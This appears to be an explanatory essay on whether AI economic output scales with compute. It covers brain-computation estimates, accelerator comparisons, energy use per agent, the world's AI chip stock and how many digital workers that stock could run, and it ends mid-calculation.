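# Economic output and computing power: can people compete with AI running on millions of accelerators?

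## What does it mean to say that economic output scales with compute?

Compute means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation done with it. AI companies need it to build and run their models, and they can get more by buying more chips. The supply of human thinking is harder to expand, because each person has one brain and the world's population grows by only about 1% a year. Some economists and AI forecasters infer from this that once AI can do the work people do, economic output will grow in line with the amount of compute, and human work will become a small part of the economy.

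### Chips, models and workers

Engineers measure the speed of AI hardware in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds or multiplies two numbers that may have a decimal point. AI models need enormous numbers of these operations, so they run on accelerators, chips built for the purpose, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Because accelerators differ a lot in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, as The Decoder reported. The unit was still in use even though the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by then.

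A company uses training compute to make a model and inference compute to run it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and every token uses inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes a third kind, experimental compute, which is used to try out ideas for new AI systems. In that paper's own model, "compute" means only inference compute. Other authors use the word to mean training compute, so it helps to check which meaning is intended.

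An agent is an AI model that runs continuously on a task, using tools and acting on the results. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count each running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI Codex as one agent. A digital worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much of a given task as one full-time person would. An agent that never stops runs 168 hours a week, about as many hours as four full-time employees work, but it may do the work of far less than one digital worker if its output is poor, or far more if it is quick and good. Li and Bye compare agents with the workforce by hours alone and warn that quality varies.

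In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo describes AGI as a way to turn compute into any kind of work, and he distinguishes knowing how to do this from having the compute to do it. A society could know how to automate a job and still have better uses for its chips. Whether it automates the job depends on the job's compute-equivalent of labour, which is the compute needed to reproduce what a person does in an hour of work.

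### The argument in steps

1. Useful thought is computation. Whatever a doctor's or an engineer's brain contributes to the job, some program on a finite amount of hardware could contribute as well.
2. Anyone with the money can buy AI by the chip and copy it.
3. Nobody can enlarge a person's brain or make a second one.
4. So the AI side of the economy grows with compute, and the human side does not.

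The opening premise requires only that AI match the results of human work, not that it work the way a brain does or feel anything. Restrepo extends it to physical work, assuming that computers can control machinery, and even to work where people value a human touch. He supposes that enough extra compute would make up for the missing human, so automating those jobs would take more compute but still be possible. Many readers will find this last assumption hard to accept.

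The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic statement about copying in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Animals learn one at a time, he wrote, whereas what one machine learns can be copied to any number of others. A big computer at the factory does the training once, and every customer's copy starts out already trained. Producing a second human expert takes another twenty-odd years of upbringing and schooling.

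Step 4 concerns only the quantity of AI labour. To reach a conclusion about output, the argument also needs extra AI labour to stay useful as it accumulates, a premise that short versions tend to leave out. Economists would state this in terms of the marginal product, the extra output gained from one more unit of an input, which also determines what that input is paid in a competitive market. If the marginal product of AI labour collapses as chips multiply, the economy can add a great deal of AI labour and grow very little.

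Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about the economics of AI for some twenty years, describes a precedent in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview from June 2024. People called "computers" once did arithmetic for a living. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but it is not worth billions of times those people's wages, because the rest of the economy did not keep up and each additional calculation was worth less. Shulman estimates that each doubling of compute has historically brought roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue.

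How strongly output scales with compute can be measured by an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. At an elasticity of one, ten times the compute gives ten times the output. At one-fifth, it gives about 1.6 times. Shulman expects the elasticity to climb from one-fifth towards one, or beyond, as computers take on more kinds of task. When a country's population doubles and its buildings and machines catch up, output roughly doubles too, because the added people bring every sort of skill. AI that could do every task ought to have a similar effect, but if it could do only nine-tenths of them, output might grow much more slowly than compute, as in the one-fifth case.

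How much the missing tenth matters depends on which work it includes. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if it must expand, or become ever more costly, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include energy supply and logistics. Supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, can stay fixed in quantity while everything else grows, so a shortage of hotel receptionists would not stop an economy as a shortage of electricity would.

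The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, can fall towards zero without anyone taking a pay cut. For example, if output doubles and total wages stay the same, the labour share halves.

### More copies, faster copies, better models

The simplest way to raise output with compute is to run more copies of an AI system, which takes inference compute. Twice as many chips will run twice as many sessions. Better software and chip design also raise the number of sessions per unit of compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. Running more copies helps most with work that splits into independent pieces, such as processing ten thousand insurance claims.

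Running each copy faster also takes inference compute, through either faster chips or more chips per copy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI systems worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps twenty. He thought the slowdown from larger models and the speedup from better chips had about cancelled out. Speed is useful when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, because adding more copies can't help there. It makes no difference while the agent is waiting for a cell culture to grow or a customer to reply.

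Making better models takes compute for training and for experiments along the way. Better models matter for work that a weaker model would get wrong however many times it tried. In other work, quantity can partly substitute for quality. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that in games like chess and Go, a small model run many times can stand in for a larger one run less often.

The same chips can serve all of these purposes, but not at the same time. Amodei expects a developer to train a model and then use the same hardware to run millions of copies of it. Until training ends, a company with a huge stock of compute may supply little labour to anyone else.

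### Competitive at what?

People who ask whether humans can stay competitive with AI may mean whether humans can do a task as well as AI, do it as cheaply, or earn a living from it.

A person can get a job over a more capable machine by costing less. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to imitate a human mind. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use them for that, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and millions of people were available for much less. He wrote that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

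Earning a living is different again, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would, even if another producer is better at making everything. Suppose an AI can produce ten contracts or twenty pages of translation in an hour, while a person can produce one contract or ten pages. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each page it translates, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. It therefore makes sense for the person to translate and the AI to write contracts. This is why being worse at everything does not by itself put anyone out of work. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that translation will pay enough to cover the rent. Amodei expects comparative advantage to keep people employed for some time, even a little past the arrival of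 very powerful AI, but to stop doing so as AI becomes cheap and broadly effective.

A person might also live on dividends or a state pension, but that income, even if large, would not make the person competitive in any of these senses.

### From Moravec's retina to the country of geniuses

The hardware half of the idea is older. In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to give a computer stereoscopic vision and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that this went against the orthodoxy of the time. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs. By 1998 Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from a comparison of the retina with robot vision programs, and he forecast that cheap machines would match it in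 the 2020s. He explained AI's slow start by the computers its researchers used. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines, so the speed of their computers stayed about the same.

The economist Robin Hanson supplied the other half. He announced a growth model in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* and set it out in full in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. It starts from a textbook equation:

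Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital, and the exponents measure how strongly output depends on each input. Hanson modifies this by writing L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it. While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines, so U is zero and wages rise with output per person. When computers become cheap enough, investors build these machines until machine labour earns no more than any other use of the hardware. Because human and machine labour are interchangeable in L, the human wage then has to fall with the price of computers, possibly below what a person needs to live on.

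Hanson set the model's exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He let population grow by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and had computer prices halve every two years. In the model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and 45% a year after it. The entire increase comes from shifting labour's exponent of 0.25 from human workers, whose number grows by 1.5% a year, to computers, whose price falls by about 35% a year. If jobs that only people can do keep an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

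Even in Hanson's model, output grows more slowly than compute, because the model has diminishing returns and other capital grows only as fast as output. The equations imply that the stock of machine labour grows at about 80% a year, the sum of the 45% and the 35%. In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows exactly as fast as compute. Hanson also assumes that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, so the 45% is best read as an illustration of the mechanism.

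Shulman started from the energy available. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Capturing 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would give each living person about a million watts, enough for 50,000 artificial brains if hardware and software became as efficient as biology. If they worked all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour, the wage of a well-paid American professional, they would do about $44 billion of work. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours a rounded-up figure of more than $50 billion. Both figures use today's prices, which a supply on that scale would surely push down. He also made a nearer-term comparison with the H100, a chip that cost about $30,000 and whose speed he judged to be close to a brain's. The same professional earns that much in 300 hours, so if software could turn the chip's speed into professional work, the chip would pay for itself within weeks.

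The slogan for this idea, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from an essay Amodei published in October 2024. The essay describes all three ways compute could raise output: millions of copies, running at many times human speed, of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in promoting this picture, but he did not claim that such a country would transform the world overnight. He proposed that economists study the marginal returns to intelligence and ask what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he thought powerful AI might be one or two years away and was using the phrase to warn about national security.

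### Which premises can be tested

Nobody can currently test whether every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of compute, or whether compute can keep growing for many decades. The rest of the argument can be compared with data.

Researchers can test whether AI does a particular job as well as a person by giving both the same job and having someone judge the results blind. Whether copies are plentiful and cheap depends on how many agents a chip can run and how the cost of an hour of their work compares with a wage. Experiments can also measure the effect of better models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gave professionals one of thirteen language models, or none, and found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6.3% cut in the time a task took. The quality of the models' unaided work rose linearly with compute, but the quality of people's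 work with AI help stayed flat across model generations. A test of assisted workers can therefore miss gains that appear when AI works alone.

The argument depends most on the premise that extra AI labour stays useful, which is also the premise with the poorest data. If Shulman is right, the return on each doubling of compute should already be rising above a fifth of a doubling. But figures on AI adoption and use are not tightly linked to output, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as a weakness of current data. Wages can't settle the question either, because in Hanson's model they rise as long as computers do only a few of the jobs, and they can keep rising for a long time before they fall. Both he and his critics would therefore expect good pay today.

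## How much computation does a human brain do, and how does an accelerator compare?

Shulman's judgement that an H100 runs at close to the speed of a brain depends on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. The standard reference is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation.

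Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. He is wary of the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s because the term can mean several things. A machine that only has to get the same results might need much less computing power than one that has to work the way a brain does. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. A builder could calculate that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the steel's job without knowing whether a better design would need far fewer.

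### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to the "mechanistic method", which asks how much calculation it would take to model the brain's cells well enough to reproduce what the brain does. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a branching fibre and reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses, of which there are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Carlsmith sets out the arithmetic most briefly in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, which gives:

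10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses per second

A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate a signal's effect on the neuron that receives it. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the biology is more complicated, and so arrives at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. With 10¹¹ neurons, the same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The top of that range is enough to run a more detailed model of the cell's electrical behaviour than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

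This leaves out some of what brains do. Synapses change as a person learns, and Carlsmith found that various models of learning fit within the same budget, although he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. Brains also send slower chemical signals, and cells other than neurons may help process information. He assumes that these add little to the total because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, or less clearly connected to the task. Most, but not all, of the experts who had formed a view agreed with him.

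The range could be too low or too high. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) built a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and Carlsmith notes that modelling the whole brain at that level of detail could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The true figure could also be below the range, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a model might not need to represent each one, and because evolution could only modify existing cells, not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

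### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The "functional method" starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, which he estimated does 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. The rest of the brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

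But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For instance, it can anticipate movement and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this estimate because nobody has shown that the task requires networks of that size.

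He also tried the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them would take the program 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To get from there to a whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much more calculation the program would need to be as good as a person, and how much of the brain a person uses for the task. His middle guesses were a hundred times more calculation and 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain:

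10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

With other guesses he got results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He rightly calls these inputs "very made-up", but it is mildly reassuring that quite pessimistic guesses still give results near the top of the range from counting spikes.

### Limits from energy and signal traffic

The "limit method" uses physics to put a ceiling on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Ordinary floating-point operations erase bits, and if each erased only one, the ceiling would be about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It falls to about 10²¹ FLOP/s for operations on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ for multipliers built as they are today.

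The argument for this ceiling is incomplete, because a brain need not do anything resembling a FLOP, and in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Several experts nevertheless told Carlsmith that the true requirement must be far below the limit. One reason is that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the physical minimum, according to a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues. Dividing the ceiling by those factors leaves roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second. A bit isn't a FLOP, but the result is close to what Carlsmith got by counting spikes.

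The "communication method" starts from how fast information moves around the brain. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, worked this out for the research group AI Impacts in traversed edges per second (TEPS). To measure a computer's TEPS, engineers have it search through a large network and count how many links it follows each second. In a brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as following a link:

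1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best supercomputer on this test in 2015, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful. Renting capacity equal to the brain's would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Grace made what she called a fairly wild guess that the price would fall tenfold every four years, so she expected it to reach $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2029.

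Large supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If brains have the same balance, the AI Impacts estimate converts to between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single Nvidia V100, a GPU capable of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and thought the brain looked no better. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, at least a hundred times below the AI Impacts range. Carlsmith did not check either estimate. The AI Impacts figure is also not independent evidence for his own range, since both come from multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates.

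### Why the estimates are so far apart

Published estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations a second. Even estimates made with the same method can differ widely, as two that Carlsmith collected show. Robert Freitas (1996) assumed 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second, which gave 10¹⁴ bits a second. He divided by 64, because supercomputers worked with 64-bit numbers, and got about 10¹² FLOP/s. Nick Bostrom (1998) assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, firing a hundred times a second. He counted five bits per signal, didn't divide by 64, and got about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The assumptions about neurons, synapses and firing rates account for a factor of 500, and the choice of unit for another 320. Carlsmith thinks many of the older estimates used firing rates that were too high.

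The largest estimates are for emulating a brain, which means copying its workings in software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated that this would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons and 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Doing a person's work, such as preparing a tax return, doesn't require simulating single molecules. But for a faithful copy of a particular person, how much detail can be left out matters a great deal, and participants at a workshop on brain emulation put the likely requirement between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

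Experts also start from different presumptions. Some accept a simple model of the neuron that has had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others presume that the detail matters until someone shows otherwise. Neuroscientists can't yet tell which presumption is right. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience techniques on a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter everything, and still failed to work out how it processed information.

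Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹, a million times as much, is required. At 10¹⁵, one H100 calculates as fast as one brain. At 10²¹, the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026 would have matched about fifteen brains. He warns that his choice of experts may have biased the estimate downwards, but the methods he trusts most give estimates well below 10²¹. Even at 10¹⁷, matching one brain would take only a hundred H100s, which would be affordable for the purposes of the economic argument.

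### One brain and two chips

The H100 dates from 2022. Nvidia's current chip is the Rubin GPU, which the company sells in racks of 72 under the name Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin reportedly generated $20 billion in revenue in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

Chip makers' headline speeds are hard to compare because they assume different kinds of calculation. A chip runs faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and faster again if it can skip calculations involving zeros, a trick called sparsity. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers with sparsity. Without sparsity the speed is half that, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* guide. Nvidia advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Rubin, but for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. For 16-bit numbers without sparsity, Rubin does 4 × 10¹⁵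 FLOP/s.

| | Human brain | H100 | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, 16-bit (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵ probably enough; 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Calculation, 8-bit (FLOP/s) | no separate estimate | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory (terabytes) | 100 to 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 10 to 256,000 | 3.35 | 19.2 |
| Power (watts) | 20 | up to 700 | about 2,500, including its share of the data centre |

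Estimates of the brain's memory are even rougher than estimates of its FLOP/s. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, put the requirement at 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Moving one byte for each signal through a synapse would take a memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, of 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second. Fiala (2007) estimated 256,000 terabytes a second, assuming that a computer would update the state of every synapse a hundred times a second.

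If these figures are even roughly right, a single chip has plenty of speed for brain-like work but very little memory for a brain's contents. Storing just 100 terabytes would take about 350 Rubins. Together they could do 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, over a thousand times what Carlsmith thinks is enough, and would draw nearly 900 kilowatts.

Language models avoid this problem because they are much smaller than a brain. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the larger models whose weights are public, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. A brain has 60 to 600 times as many synapses, though nobody knows whether one parameter does about the same job as one synapse. At four bits each, the parameters take up 0.8 terabytes, which fits on three Rubins.

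### Why equal FLOP/s doesn't mean equal ability

A pocket calculator does a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it multiplies ten-digit numbers better than any person. Brains and computers are each very efficient at some tasks and inefficient at others, which a single number for speed doesn't show.

A chip also seldom reaches its rated speed. To generate each token, a chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. Reading them takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07, so if the chip serves only one user, its calculating units sit idle more than 99% of the time. For this reason, Nvidia describes text generation as fundamentally limited by memory. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many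 sessions together, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every session. But each session also needs memory for its own text, which limits how many can share a chip.

Carlsmith's most important reservation is that his estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assumes a program that uses the hardware well already exists. Training such a program can take vastly more computation than running it, so a laboratory could have enough chips to run a human-level system but far too few to train one. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself.

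Once trained, a model may need far less computation than a brain for a given task, or far more. If DeepSeek V4 Pro used all its parameters for every token, it would need about 3 × 10¹² FLOP to write one, not counting the computation for reading its input and attending to earlier text. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the model could write about 300 tokens, a long paragraph, with the computation a brain does in one second. A person who took five minutes to write the same paragraph would have used about 300 times as much computation as the model.

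Suppose a person can answer a question about a picture in one second, while the model needs ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each to get it right. On the same assumption, the model has used about 300 times as much computation as the person. The model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so it actually uses less computation than this estimate in both cases. Some tasks may be beyond a model in any number of attempts, and for those tasks no ratio can convert its FLOP/s into a brain's.

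### How many watts does an agent use?

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would do 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per watt, about 35 times as much as an H100, which does 1.4 × 10¹² at full power. Rubin does about the same as the H100 with 16-bit numbers, even including its share of the data centre's other power use. The comparison with the brain is very uncertain, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation implies anything from a third of the H100's efficiency to 3,500 times it.

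Measuring the power an AI system uses while it works avoids the need to estimate the brain's FLOP/s. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, introduced a benchmark of this kind in June in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The company had recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. It replayed the sessions on various systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro and increased the number of simultaneous agents until each system became too slow. Three-quarters of requests had to reach a set output speed, and on the slowest tier 95% had to start producing text within ten seconds.

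Nvidia gave the results for two of its systems as 61,400 agents per megawatt on the GB300, the generation before Rubin, and 2,600 on the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. In watts per agent:

1,000,000 ÷ 61,400 = about 16 watts (GB300)

1,000,000 ÷ 2,600 = about 385 watts (H200)

An agent on the GB300 draws slightly less power than a brain's 20 watts, and one on the H200 about nineteen times as much. Each GB300 chip served 57.5 agents, against 1.4 for each H200. Nvidia credits the difference to software and to the fast links that let 72 GB300 chips work as one machine. Tuning may also explain some of the gap. Nvidia's engineers configured the GB300 for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

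Sources disagree about how fast these agents were working. Artificial Analysis set its tiers at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent, and Nvidia's news announcement also gives the first two. But Nvidia's technical article, which contains the 61,400 and 2,600 figures, labels them as results at 30 tokens a second. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives a second-hand figure of 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens a second. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt in both cases, so the 61,400 figure was probably measured at 30. At 20 tokens a second, an agent would then need only about 11 watts. Serving an agent faster takes more power, so a figure for watts per agent is meaningless without its speed. Artificial Analysis has since changed its headline measure from the number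 of agents to total tokens processed, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

The 16 watts also covers only the accelerator and its memory, not ordinary processors, networking and cooling. If those doubled the total, a GB300 agent would use 33 watts, more than a brain. But a person's whole body uses about 100 watts, day and night. Dividing a full week's energy by 40 working hours gives 420 watt-hours for each hour worked, slightly more than an agent on the H200 uses, though this includes energy people would use even if they didn't have jobs.

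Newer hardware should reduce the power per agent further. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that Vera Rubin had delivered up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on a similar benchmark. Nvidia measured this itself, at 160 tokens a second per user. The gain may well be smaller at slower speeds, but even a tenfold gain would bring the power per agent below 2 watts.

These figures don't show that an agent is the equal of a person, because AgentPerf measures how fast a system delivers tokens and counts a session whether or not it produces anything useful. The benchmark also replaces each use of a tool with a short delay, so the agents don't run the code. The energy used for a finished job is the power multiplied by the hours each attempt takes and the number of attempts. Compared with the brain's 20 watts alone, an agent at 16 watts uses less energy if it takes less than about 1.2 times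 as long as the person, while one at 385 watts has to be about nineteen times as fast. At 20 tokens a second, or some 900 words a minute, an agent writes faster than anyone can type, but whether it saves energy depends on how much of that writing has to be thrown away.

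## How many workers' worth of AI can existing accelerators run?

The number of agents in the world depends on how many chips AI companies have and how many agents each chip can serve. Chip makers rarely disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts, press reports and analysts' figures.

### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The January 2026 count of 15 million is close to Epoch's current figure for the end of September 2025. New chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six.

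Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing their top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales* says that most of Epoch's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Epoch tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service. Neither should matter much, because the five supply most of the world's AI compute and most of their chips are less than two years old. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the US and about 10% to China.

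Epoch AI estimates that total computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. That average includes a rush in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold a year. Since 2024, Epoch AI found, additions have grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. If they keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Chip makers sold roughly 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so selling 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year.

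Capacity to run agents has been growing faster than compute, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Agents need a lot of memory and fast links between chips, and FLOP/s doesn't measure improvements in either. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that includes both.

### The largest fleets

The leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to smaller developers, to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and to AI for images, biology and robotics, among other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers, counting chips they rent as well as chips they own:

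| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's growth is the easiest to follow because the company has disclosed its data centres' electrical power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its power supply, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in two years. Research and training used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and the rest ran models for users.

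The fleets have grown considerably since then. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings. That spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold.

### From OpenAI's chips to seven million workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5, its main model at the time. Epoch divided the number of tokens OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the number that would match one person's working day.

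1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them for inference, or about 480,000.
2. Chips running a language model reach only about 5 to 30% of their rated speed. Allowing for that, the 480,000 could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
3. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
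4. As a second approach, Epoch started from usage. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for businesses that connect their own software to the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens.

Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It found this plausible because Google had reported 980 trillion tokens a month, or just over 30 trillion a day. But Epoch has since written that Google's totals very likely include input tokens as well as output tokens, so the comparison gives the estimate less support.

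It is harder to say how many tokens a person's working day is worth. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in eight hours:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 = about 80 million workers

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. For some work it is worth more. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take. In software it seems to be worth less. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has a set of mostly software-related tasks and knows how long each takes a person. For a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million:

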